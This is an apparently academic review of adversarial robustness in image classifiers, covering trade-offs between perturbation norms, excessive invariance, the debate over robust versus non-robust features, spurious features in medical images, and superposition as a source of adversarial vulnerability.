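A robust classifier can exist even if a training program cannot find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that for any number of training examples, there is a family of tasks that each have a classifier with 100% robust accuracy, but on which every learning method has an average robust accuracy below 51%. A simple learning method still always finds a classifier with 100% clean accuracy on these tasks. The family is artificial, so the result shows only that separated classes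 do not guarantee success, not that photographs are equally hard to learn from.

Tramèr and Boneh's experiments are better evidence about photographs than the artificial task, and they indicate a partial conflict between robustness to different attacks. In the artificial task, a classifier that withstands one attack fails against the other. On CIFAR-10, a network trained jointly against L∞ and L1 attacks had an accuracy of 64.1% averaged over the two attacks, and 61.1% under the worse attack for each image. The two numbers are close because, on most images, the network resisted either both attacks or neither. Some images seem easier to classify robustly under any attack.

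The theorem probably identifies a real source of conflict, since features that survive tiny changes to every pixel are often different from features that survive large changes to a few. But this conflict explains only a small part of the failures on attacks absent from training. The network that Croce and Hein retrained began with 8% accuracy under L1 attacks. Retraining raised that accuracy by 50 points and lowered accuracy under L∞ attacks by 11 points. If the two kinds of robustness were close to mutually exclusive, this result would have been impossible. The original network lacked L1 robustness mostly because its training had not required it.

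### Attacks that combine named perturbations

A network that resists noise and rotation separately may still fail when an attacker combines a little of each. Tramèr and Boneh tested this with an attacker who must split one budget between the two. For example, an attacker who uses 40% of the permitted rotation can use at most 60% of the permitted noise.

For a linear classifier, splitting the budget between two norms gives the attacker no advantage. The combined attack shifts the classifier's score by a weighted average of the shifts from the two full attacks, which cannot exceed the larger of the two.

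Shifting an image is different because, in the artificial task, moving the strong feature by one position can do as much damage as the largest permitted move. The attacker can make this small move and then use the rest of the budget for noise.

Networks trained jointly on both kinds of attack followed the same pattern. When the attacker could divide the budget between L∞ noise and rotation with shifts, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Dividing it between L∞ and L1 noise lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

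An attack that mixes two norms can defeat every classifier in some settings. For example, an input might have 10,000 weak features with a mean of 0.02 and a strong feature that is right about 98% of the time, with full budgets of 0.03 for L∞ and 3 for L1. Tramèr and Boneh describe a non-linear classifier that is right at least 65% of the time against the worse of the two single-norm attacks. But an attacker who uses two thirds of the L∞ budget and one third of the L1 budget can change every weak feature by 0.02 and the strong feature by 1. This sets both the mean of the weak features and the strong feature itself to zero. The input then contains no information about the label, so no classifier can be right more than half the time.

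A designer can add combinations to the training list, but the list grows quickly. Ten kinds of perturbation form 45 pairs, before counting groups of three or the different ways to divide each budget. The compute needed for Tramèr and Boneh's training methods rises in proportion to the number of attack types.

### Perturbation sets that include a different object

A designer could enlarge one perturbation set until it covers most of what an attacker might do, instead of adding more perturbations to the list. But the model may then give the same answer even when the object has changed. This fault, excessive invariance, is the opposite of the excessive sensitivity that ordinary adversarial examples exploit, in which the answer changes although the object has not.

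Networks can have this fault without adversarial training. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built an ImageNet classifier that can be run backwards, from its output to the original image. Its output contains 1,000 class scores and many other numbers that play no part in the classification. They combined the class scores from one photograph with the other numbers from a second photograph and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the class scores of the first. They found the same fault in an ordinary ResNet-152 with a gradient-based search.

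Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label, but not for using all the evidence that would matter to a person.

Training for stability can make the problem worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) starts with the extreme case of a classifier that gives every image the same label. This classifier is perfectly stable because no perturbation can change its answer, but it is useless.

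Their more realistic example is an MNIST classifier that rounds every pixel to black or white before classifying the digit, which makes it very robust to L∞ noise. But rounding also erases a grey stroke with a brightness of 0.49. If that stroke makes a 1 look like a 4, the classifier still outputs 1 even though a person sees a 4.

Tramèr and colleagues show that no choice of budget removes the difficulty. For any image, let ε* be the size of the smallest change that would give it a different correct label. Some changes larger than ε* leave the correct label the same. A budget below ε* excludes these harmless changes, so the model may fail on them, while a budget above ε* includes an image of something else and requires the model to give it the old label.

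In one example, replacing the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple changes the image by an L2 norm of 19, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible. Any L2 ball around the original photograph large enough to include that noise also includes the pineapple image.

On MNIST, training for robustness made a network excessively invariant to changes larger than its training budget, without making it robust to attacks of that size. The network was trained with an L∞ budget of 0.2 and had only 6% robust accuracy against attacks with a budget of 0.3. It was also worse than an undefended network at detecting when edits of 0.3 or more had changed the digit.

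This fault lowers test scores only if the test set contains images that expose it. MNIST digits, for example, are all centred and upright. Tramèr and colleagues note that the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit in this dataset is an 8, and the clue survives changes of 0.4 per pixel, but it would be much less useful for handwriting in general. Adding small rotations and shifts during training made the networks agree with people more often about edited digits, but networks trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than an undefended one.

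Even the much smaller standard budget on CIFAR-10 can change what an image appears to show. In the labelling study from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, the human raters and GPT-4 judged that 727 (about 7% of the full test set) of the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the network no longer clearly showed the labelled object. For 39% of those 727 images, the network and most of the human raters agreed on a label other than the original, because the picture now seemed to show a different object.

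The remaining 1,902 images still showed the right object, so most of the network's errors were real failures. Removing the 727 doubtful images raised its robust accuracy only from 73.7% to 79.5%. But doubtful images are likely to become a bigger problem as defences improve. The paper cites earlier evidence that perturbations fool people more easily when the attacker computes them for a robust network. In its preliminary results, the attacks used in adversarial training also produced some images that no longer matched their labels, so a network trained on them can learn to ignore a real change of object.

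## What makes a learned feature good or bad

Adversarial training changes which features a network relies on. A feature is a property that the network computes from the input and can use for its answer, such as how furry an animal looks or whether a faint pattern runs through the pixels. Researchers call features bad for several reasons, most of which refer to a particular perturbation set or change in the data. A designer therefore cannot remove the bad features once and expect the network to withstand everything.

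### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The usual definitions come from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They assume two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f turns each image x into a number, and over the whole dataset these numbers have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The feature is *useful* if

> E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

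The product y · f(x) is positive when the feature points to the correct class, so a useful feature points the right way on average. It is *robustly useful* if this remains true after an attacker has made the most harmful change δ in the perturbation set Δ:

> E[ min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

A *useful but non-robust* feature predicts the label on clean images, but an attacker can make its average correlation with the label negative, so that it tends to indicate the wrong class.

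A feature can be robust for one Δ and non-robust for another. In Tramèr and Boneh's artificial task, the sum of the weak features is robust to the L1 attack but not to the L∞ attack, and the opposite is true of the strong feature.

Ordinary training rewards a feature only for helping to predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues argue that networks therefore learn predictive but non-robust features, and that attackers exploit them.

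Linear features show what makes a feature fragile. A linear feature is a weighted sum of the pixel values, with weights *a*. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, showed that an attack with budget ε lowers its average by

> ε · ‖a‖\* ÷ (standard deviation of the weighted sum across images)

where ‖a‖\* is the furthest that an attacker with a budget of 1 can move the sum. A feature is fragile if images differ little in it compared with what the attacker can add. On CIFAR-10 photographs of trucks and frogs, high-frequency patterns were individually less useful and less robust than low-frequency ones. Adding many fragile patterns together produced a feature that was useful but still non-robust.

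Goh also found a flaw in the definitions. A blend of one robust, predictive feature and one fragile, useless feature counts as useful but non-robust, even though its only predictive part is robust. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls the definition vacuous because for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the real data. The case that non-robust features matter in practice therefore depends on two experiments, not on the definitions alone.

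### Training on robust features only

In one experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether a network could become robust through its training images alone, without adversarial training. They built a new version of CIFAR-10 as follows:

1. They adversarially trained a network with an L2 budget of 0.5.
2. For each training image, they recorded the values in the network's last hidden layer, which are the features it uses for its answer.
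3. They picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels until the hidden layer had nearly the same values as for the original image.
4. They gave the adjusted image the original image's label.

In the new images, the robust network's features still predict the label, but other features mostly do not, because they come from a randomly chosen picture. Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way. As a control, they repeated the procedure with the features of an ordinary network. The table gives percentage accuracy on the original test images.

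| Training | Clean | L2 attack, budget 0.25 | L2 attack, budget 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
| Ordinary, images with the robust network's features | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Ordinary, images with the ordinary network's features | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Changing only the training images raised robust accuracy at the smaller budget from 4.5% to 48.2%, so ordinary training does not always produce a fragile network. This is still far below the robust accuracy from adversarial training. Part of the gap comes from the difference between the new images and real ones, since robust accuracy was 62.5% on test images that had gone through the same procedure.

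Ilyas and colleagues ran stronger L2 attacks with up to 2,500 steps, and accuracy fell by no more than two points. However, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues found only limited robustness when they ran AutoAttack with an L∞ norm on a network trained this way. The change of norm may explain much of the difference, because the procedure keeps the features of a network trained against L2 attacks.

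### Training on images with the wrong labels

The other experiment tested whether non-robust features predict labels on real photographs. Ilyas and colleagues took a picture of a cat, for example, and changed it by an L2 distance of at most 0.5 until an ordinary network classified it as a dog. They labelled the picture "dog", although people would still see a cat. They altered and relabelled the whole training set this way, trained a new network on it, and tested that network on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

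With each wrong label chosen at random, the new network classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, against 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, each class always received the label of the next class in the list, so the visible content of the training images consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The network still classified 43.7% of the test images correctly. It gave the answer that the visible content would suggest, the next class in the list, for only 16.2%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with next-class labels.

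Ilyas and colleagues supported their interpretation with a control in which they repeated the next-class version using perturbations computed for an adversarially trained network. A new network trained on these images gave the correct label for 5.8% of test images and the next class for 65.5%. Because the perturbations lacked strongly predictive non-robust features, the new network had learned to associate the visible content with the wrong labels.

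The experiment also answers Goh's point about blended features. If a perturbation had reversed only the useless part of a blend, the network would have learned the wrong class from the predictive part. The result also suggests that one network's adversarial examples often fool another because both have learned similar non-robust features. Consistent with this, designs that learned more from the relabelled images were easier to fool with attacks computed for the original network.

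### Objections and replies

The online journal *Distill* published several comments on the paper in August 2019, including Goh's and Nakkiran's. One commenter, Eric Wallace, suggested that the second network might be copying the first. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the result holds across different network designs, which rules out copying the weights. They had claimed that the second network copies the first network's features, and this could produce accuracy on real photographs only if those features predicted real labels.

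The perturbations may also contain faint traces of robust features. With random labels, a robust feature starts out unrelated to the label, so even a slight push towards the target class makes it informative. To measure this leakage, Goh (2019) trained a linear classifier on the relabelled images in *Robust Feature Leakage*, using only ten provably robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy on the real test set after training with random labels, but only 6.8%, below chance, after training with next-class labels. The 63.3% result with random labels therefore overstates what non-robust features can do alone, while the 43.7% result with next-class labels looks sound. Engstrom and colleagues accepted the concern and said it was one reason they designed the next-class version.

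Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples use no predictive features. The method searches for a perturbation that fools one network while ten others, trained from different random weights, still classify the image correctly. With L2 attacks, these perturbations transferred to a newly trained network 1.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% for ordinary ones. In the next-class experiment, training on them gave 2.8% accuracy on correct labels, compared with 33.2% for ordinary perturbations. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs".

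Nakkiran also built a task in which every image is nearly all black or all white, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier can resist changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on this task. A ResNet-18 that had memorised its 10,000 training images, including the wrong labels, misclassified almost all test images after changes of 0.01. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network, so the vulnerability came from overfitting and not from fragile features in the images.

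Engstrom and colleagues agreed that such bugs exist and said they had never meant to deny it. They claim that fixing every bug would still leave the vulnerability caused by useful non-robust features. The evidence supports this narrower claim but also means that even a perfect choice of features would not guarantee robustness.

Li and colleagues later objected that a truly useful feature should help under many training methods. They trained networks on images containing only robust or only non-robust features, using supervised training and three methods that need no labels. In the worst case on CIFAR-10, networks trained on robust features reached 79% of the accuracy that the same method achieved on natural images, compared with 31% for non-robust features. The usefulness of non-robust features thus depends more on the training method, but this doesn't undo the finding that they predict labels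 for ordinary classifiers, which are the networks under attack.

### Three ways to be bad

A feature can be bad because an attacker can reverse it, because it stops predicting the label in new data, or because people cannot understand it. Discussions of robustness often treat these three faults as one.

A feature is robust or non-robust relative to a set of perturbations, and stable or spurious relative to a distribution shift, meaning a difference between the training data and the data the model is used on. A spurious feature, or shortcut, predicts the label in training but not under the shift of interest. Whether a feature is meaningful depends on what people can see and understand. The table gives an example for each combination of robustness and stability.

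| | Stable under the shift | Spurious under the shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Robust to small pixel changes** | The shape of a kidney in a CT scan, when the scan comes from a new hospital | A bright mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images, when the scan comes from a new hospital |
| **Non-robust to small pixel changes** | Faint patterns in CIFAR-10 photographs, when the test uses newly collected photographs | Faint patterns in retinal scans, when the scans are blurred or noisy |

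The problem with the hospital mark occurs in practice. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) cites networks for detecting pneumonia and COVID-19 that relied on hospital-specific markers and did poorly elsewhere. Changing an image by a few brightness levels barely alters a large, bright mark, so norm-bounded attacks would not expose a network's reliance on it.

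Ilyas and colleagues studied the faint patterns in photographs. Their network trained on next-class labels scored 44% on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, and about the same on the original test set. The network trained on random labels fell from 63% on the original to 55% on CIFAR-10.1. These patterns remain predictive in new photographs, even though an attacker can reverse them.

A robust or stable feature is not necessarily meaningful to people. People can easily see the hospital mark. In MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.4 per pixel, the number of bright pixels is a robust feature, but people read digits by their strokes, which are non-robust.

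Networks often learn spurious features even when better ones are available. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives several reasons. The training task usually does not rule out spurious features, training tends to favour whichever feature is easier to learn, and a spurious feature may contain less noise than the relevant one. Networks sometimes use the spurious feature instead of the relevant one even when it is no easier to learn.

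### Why removing bad features may not be enough

These distinctions lead to an argument against removing bad features once and for all:

1. A feature is non-robust only relative to a perturbation set, and spurious only relative to a shift.
2. Training against one perturbation set penalises only the features that fail under that set.
3. Some features survive that set but fail under another set or shift.
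4. So removing the features that are bad for one set need not remove those that are bad for the next.

By definition, a feature is bad only relative to a perturbation set, but how adversarial training affects features outside that set has to be tested. Moayeri and colleagues did this with image backgrounds. They compared 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks with ordinary ones on pictures of objects pasted onto new backgrounds. A network's "background gap" is the accuracy it loses when the new background comes from a random class instead of the object's own class.

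Nine of the ten L2-trained networks and five of the ten L∞-trained networks had a larger gap than the ordinary ones. One L2-trained ResNet-50 lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary version. Adversarial training had increased the network's reliance on a spurious feature. Common corruptions do not expose this reliance, because a blurred or noisy photograph still shows the object against its usual background.

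Suppose a linear model is trained on data in which a real feature and a spurious one carry the same signal. The model can give the real feature a weight of 1, or each feature a weight of ½. An L2 attacker with budget ε can move the output by at most ε in the first case but only 0.71ε in the second, because the attacker has to divide the budget between two features. Using the spurious feature therefore makes the model more robust to L2 attacks.

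An L∞ attacker can change both features by the full budget ε, so splitting the weight between them gives no protection. But if the spurious feature varies three times as much as the real one, a weight of ⅓ on the spurious feature alone is enough, and the attacker can move the output by only ε/3.

Moayeri and colleagues also produced this effect in a network. They tinted CIFAR-10 images red or green so that the tint helped to predict the class. When the tint was a more reliable predictor, the network was more accurate under attack on test images with the same link between tint and class. A network can therefore get a better robustness score by using a spurious feature.

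Adversarial training does not always have this effect. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found that L∞ perturbations can reduce reliance on a spurious feature when its link to the label is only moderate. They can also reduce it when the link is strong, if the real feature is easier to learn. The evidence comes from linear classifiers on artificial data with two features, so it is unclear how often these conditions hold for photographs.

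### Evidence from medical images

The argument shows only that bad features *need not* overlap from one set to the next. Often they do overlap, and removing one group then helps more widely. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, measured this on five datasets of small medical images. For each dataset they trained three networks:

- **Ordinary:** this network could use every feature.
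- **Robust:** this network had adversarial training with an L∞ budget of 4/255, which discourages non-robust features.
- **Non-robust only:** this network trained on perturbed images with random wrong labels, as in the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues.

They tested all three on clean images, on images with corruptions such as noise, blur and altered contrast, and under AutoAttack with the same L∞ budget. The table shows results for tissue slides (PathMNIST) and retinal scans (OctMNIST) as percentage balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for each class.

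| Images | Network | Clean | Corrupted | Attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tissue slides | Ordinary | 88.6 | 24.9 | 0 |
| Tissue slides | Robust | 76.1 | 45.8 | 57.5 |
| Retinal scans | Ordinary | 82.9 | 27.7 | 0 |
| Retinal scans | Robust | 72.6 | 60.9 | 59.0 |

The network trained only on non-robust features scored 59.2% on clean tissue slides, compared with 11% for guessing. On chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST), it scored 81.6%, close to the robust network's 83.7%. Because the labels were random, leaked robust features may account for some of this accuracy.

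Discouraging non-robust features lowered accuracy on clean images by 2 to 12 points, but on most of the datasets it raised accuracy on corrupted images by 8 to 33 points. Many features that fail under L∞ attacks evidently fail under corruptions too. Networks that used only non-robust features support this explanation, since they scored only slightly above chance on corrupted images in four of the five datasets.

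The overlap between features that withstand a deliberate attack and features that withstand corruptions is far from complete. On tissue slides, the robust network lost 30 points under corruptions but only 19 under a deliberate attack, so features that survived the specified perturbations failed under ordinary noise and blur. Chest X-rays were the exception in the other direction, because the network using only non-robust features still did well on corrupted images and the robust network was not the best of the three. Discarding every non-robust feature would have removed some that were stable under these corruptions.

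Mouton and colleagues conclude that the choice should depend on where a hospital will use the model. That is sensible, but their tests don't cover the shift that matters most in practice, because all the corruptions were artificial and none of the images came from a new hospital. The tests would not have caught a network that relies on a scanner mark that misleads it elsewhere. They also did not train any network on the corruptions, which might have narrowed the gap, and they used only one convolutional design on images of 32 by 32 pixels.

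Even on clean images, non-robust features help on average but not on every image. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. On 10.0% of the photographs, only the ordinary network was right, and on 4.3%, only the adversarially trained one was. Zhang and colleagues argue that non-robust features had misled the ordinary network on that 4.3%. When they filtered the high frequencies out of those photographs, the ordinary network classified 31.8% of them correctly.

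This evidence is weaker than it looks. The photographs were selected because the ordinary network misclassified them, so its accuracy on them started at zero and no alteration could lower it. Cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the photographs from the group, but a similar number of others replaced them. Misleading features could cause this turnover, but so could borderline photographs.

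### Whether some features are always good

The argument does not rule out features that stay good under every change that preserves the label, and a defender of the single clean-up could appeal to them. The shape of an animal may come close. But such features are hard to identify. If every cow in the training data stands on grass, the data fit "cow shape" and "grass" equally well, just as Gourdeau and colleagues' strings fit two different rules. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) notes that telling such features apart is impossible in general without further information.

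Edited images can supply that information, for example by putting the cow on a beach. A complete set of such edits would force the network to rely only on the stable features. But a designer can edit only known shortcuts, and real data contain several shortcuts at once. Earlier work cited in the paper found that suppressing one shortcut can make a network rely more on another, which researchers call the Whac-a-Mole effect.

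## How features overlap inside a network

A designer with a complete list of bad features would still have to remove them without damaging the good ones. That is hard if both kinds share neurons, and they probably do, because a layer seems to hold far more features than it has neurons. This overlap may also explain some adversarial examples, since an attacker could change one feature by making small changes to hundreds of others that overlap with it. This explanation works well in small artificial networks, but the evidence from real image classifiers is mixed.

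### Features as directions

For each image, a layer with *m* neurons outputs *m* numbers, which define a point in *m*-dimensional space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats a feature as a direction in that space. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the direction for "furry" is (1, 0) and for "metallic" is (0.6, 0.8). An image with a furriness of 2 and a metallic value of 1 produces 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8).

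To read a feature, the next layer multiplies this output by the feature's direction, number by number, and adds up the products. Reading "furry" gives 2.6, although the true value is 2. The extra 0.6 is *interference* from "metallic". In general, if every direction has length 1,

> reading of feature j = a_j + sum over other features i of [ a_i × (overlap of i and j) ]

Here a_j is the true value of feature j, and the overlap between two directions is the same sum of products. It is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones.

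A space of *m* dimensions has at most *m* mutually perpendicular directions. If a layer represents more than *m* features, some of their directions must overlap, which is called *superposition*. The overlaps can be small because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in a toy network that compresses a list of feature values x and then tries to rebuild it:

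> h = Wx
>
> x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is one feature's direction, b is a list of adjustable offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With five features and two dimensions, the arrangement depended on how often the features were active. When they were always active, the network gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and did not represent the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

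Neighbouring corners of a regular pentagon overlap by 0.31, and corners further apart by −0.81. If one feature has the value 1 and the rest are zero, the readings for the other four equal their overlaps with it. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and a small negative offset can remove the positive ones, though it also lowers the true reading. This correction works badly when several features are active together, so superposition suits features that are rarely active. Many features of photographs are rarely active, since most parts of a picture do not contain, for example, a dog's head.

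### How interference adds up under attack

In a toy network without superposition, the output for the first feature depends only on the first input, with weights (1, 0, 0, 0, …). Elhage and colleagues note that with superposition the weights look more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), where ε is small, so an attacker can also change the output through the other inputs.

Suppose a target feature overlaps with 400 others by 0.1 each, and an attacker may change the feature values by a total L2 length of 0.5. Spending the whole budget on the target moves its reading by 0.5. Alternatively, the attacker can spread the budget evenly over the other 400 features:

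1. Each feature changes by 0.5 ÷ √400 = 0.025.
2. Each change adds 0.025 × 0.1 = 0.0025 to the target's reading.
3. Together, the changes add 400 × 0.0025 = 1.0.

The target's reading moves twice as far, although the attacker has not changed the target itself. For *k* features that each overlap with the target by *c*, and a budget of *B*, the movement is

> k × (B ÷ √k) × c = B × c × √k

A direct attack moves the reading by *B*, so interference moves it further when *c*√*k* is greater than 1. With an overlap of 0.1, this requires more than 100 features. The best attack combines both methods and moves the reading by *B*√(1 + *kc*²), which is 1.12 in the example. If the directions are spread evenly through the space, 1 + *kc*² equals the number of features per dimension. In the example, this is 5, with 401 features in about 80 dimensions.

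A random change of the same length typically moves the target by only 0.06, because most contributions cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues described the same difference for pixels. Superposition is one possible reason a network would have so many small weights on things irrelevant to the answer.

How much an attacker gains from interference also depends on the norm that limits the attack. Suppose each neighbour overlaps the target feature by 0.1. An L1 attacker gains nothing from interference, because a budget of 0.5 used on the neighbours moves the target by only 0.05, compared with 0.5 if used on the target directly. An L∞ attacker can change every feature by the full budget, so more than ten neighbours together can move the target further than changing it directly would. Reducing overlap should therefore help much more against L∞ attacks than against L1 attacks.

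This calculation assumes that the attacker can set every feature freely. Someone altering a photograph can change only its pixels, and may not be able to move 400 chosen features independently that way. The network's offsets can also suppress interference until the total interference becomes too large.

Elhage and colleagues tested whether superposition makes toy networks more vulnerable to adversarial attacks, using L2 attacks 10% as long as the average input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. More data would not necessarily help, because superposition can be the best solution even with unlimited data. In a brief experiment, adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminating it took attacks 80% as long as the input. They hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples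 in practice.

### Changing superposition in small networks

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, studied toy networks that compress 100 equally important features into 20 dimensions. To change the amount of superposition, they varied how often each feature was active, from always to 10% of the time, across 30 networks. Rarer features led to more superposition, and the networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to L2 attacks. In one clear exception, vulnerability dipped when the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

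Making features rarer also changes the data used to test the network, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that this change should make networks with rarer features look more robust, because fewer active features leave an attacker fewer open paths through the ReLUs. If so, the comparison understates the effect of superposition.

Gorton and Lewis also tested whether adversarial training changes superposition, by training the same toy networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. For features of a given rarity, adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension. In the pair of networks they examined closely, the ordinary one had about twice as much average interference as the robust one. However, the robust networks often resisted attacks better than their amount of superposition predicted. Gorton and Lewis suggest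 that some arrangements of overlapping features are more vulnerable than others, which would also explain the dip for opposite pairs.

### Sparse autoencoders and real classifiers

In a toy network, researchers know the true features because they put them in the data. In a real classifier they have to estimate them, usually with a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a second, small network trained to rebuild a layer's output from a few active features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use a simple version:

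> z = ReLU(W_enc x + b)
>
> x′ = W_dec z
>
> loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of z)

Here x is the layer's output and z is a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one candidate feature. The first term of the loss penalises errors in the rebuilt output, and the second penalises heavy use of the features. If the layer's output is a sum of a few feature directions, the columns should end up close to those directions.

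Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18 networks adversarially trained on ImageNet with L2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 or 5. The autoencoders kept only the 8, 16 or 32 largest entries of z. With the same number of entries, the autoencoders reconstructed layer outputs more accurately for the more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, because features should be easier to separate when fewer of them overlap. They could think of no other explanation, but adversarial training may also discard fine detail, so that a layer's output varies in fewer ways and is easier to reconstruct regardless of how much its features overlap.

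In the last stage of the network, clean images activated 126 features on average, and images attacked with projected gradient descent activated 351. A one-step attack raised the count only to 128. The larger increase under projected gradient descent fits the idea that attacks work by disturbing many features at once, but an autoencoder trained on clean images may also need more features to describe any unfamiliar output.

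These experiments on real networks test whether changing robustness changes superposition. Nobody has tested whether reducing superposition throughout a real network makes it more robust, and Gorton and Lewis had no method for reducing it that widely. A designer who hopes to improve robustness by reducing overlap needs evidence from such a test.

Even the effect of adversarial training on superposition is less consistent than the toy networks suggest. Bereska and colleagues measured it through p_i, each autoencoder feature's share of the total activation, which they turned into a number of "effective features":

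> F = exp( − sum over i of p_i × ln p_i )

Four features with equal shares of the activation count as 4. If one feature has 97% of the activation and the other three have 1% each, they count as about 1.2. Dividing this count, F, by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition.

Bereska and colleagues adversarially trained networks of different sizes on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. On two-class tasks, the number of effective features increased, at most doubling. On ten-class tasks it generally fell, by up to 60%. The narrowest single-layer networks lost features on every digit task, while the widest gained them even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell in the early layers and rose sharply in the deeper ones. They suggest that adversarial training adds defensive features if a network has spare capacity and otherwise forces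 it to drop some.

These results contradict the simple claim that robustness requires less superposition. They may be compatible with Gorton and Lewis's ResNet-18 result, because ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, is a harder task, and harder tasks should favour dropping features. The two measures also differ, since F records how evenly activation is spread over the autoencoder's features rather than how much their directions overlap. A network could therefore gain effective features while reducing the overlaps that an attacker can exploit.

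### Whether attacks follow the overlaps

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, measured overlap without an autoencoder. They looked at the last layer of a classifier, which has one direction for each class and uses it to compute that class's score. These directions are the rows of the final weight matrix, so their overlaps are known exactly.

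Their toy task gives the network several pieces of evidence for each of *k* classes and asks which class has the largest total. The network is linear and has to squeeze the evidence through *m* dimensions. If W_e is the matrix that does the squeezing, and w_s and w_t are the directions of the current class and the attacker's target class, the best L2 attack on the gap between their scores is proportional to

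> W_eᵀ (w_t − w_s)

This changes the evidence for every class whose direction overlaps with w_t − w_s, including classes that have nothing to do with the attack. Perturbations found by projected gradient descent matched the formula closely, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. In a linear network this is almost guaranteed, because the gradient of that gap is the formula itself. The effect of squeezing on robustness is more informative:

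| Robust accuracy (%) | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network with 2 dimensions | 98.7 | 75.8 | 31.0 | 11.1 |
| Network with 5 dimensions | 92.0 | 87.2 | 59.0 | 33.5 |

The toy networks also suggest why attacks transfer from one network to another. When the evidence for different classes varied independently, networks trained from different random weights arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the data contained strong correlations, the networks arranged the classes in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred.

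Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the ten class scores. An attack that made one network classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", much as the overlaps predicted. The table gives the overall correlation between predicted and actual side effects, excluding the original and target classes. It also gives accuracy under an L∞ attack with a budget of 2/255 and under the 15 common corruptions, both from a separate set of measurements on the same design.

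| Dimensions | Average overlap between classes | Correlation with side effects | Clean (%) | Attacked (%) | Corrupted (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6 | 11.5 | 50.2 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2 | 12.9 | 66.5 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5 | 13.4 | 74.8 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1 | 13.8 | 77.2 |

The overlaps predict the side effects well only when the layer is very narrow. Some of that success is unavoidable, because with two dimensions all ten class scores depend on the same two numbers. With ten dimensions, the correlation between overlaps and side effects is only 0.16. Superposition can also arise without a deliberately narrow layer. When Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, the number of dimensions the network effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

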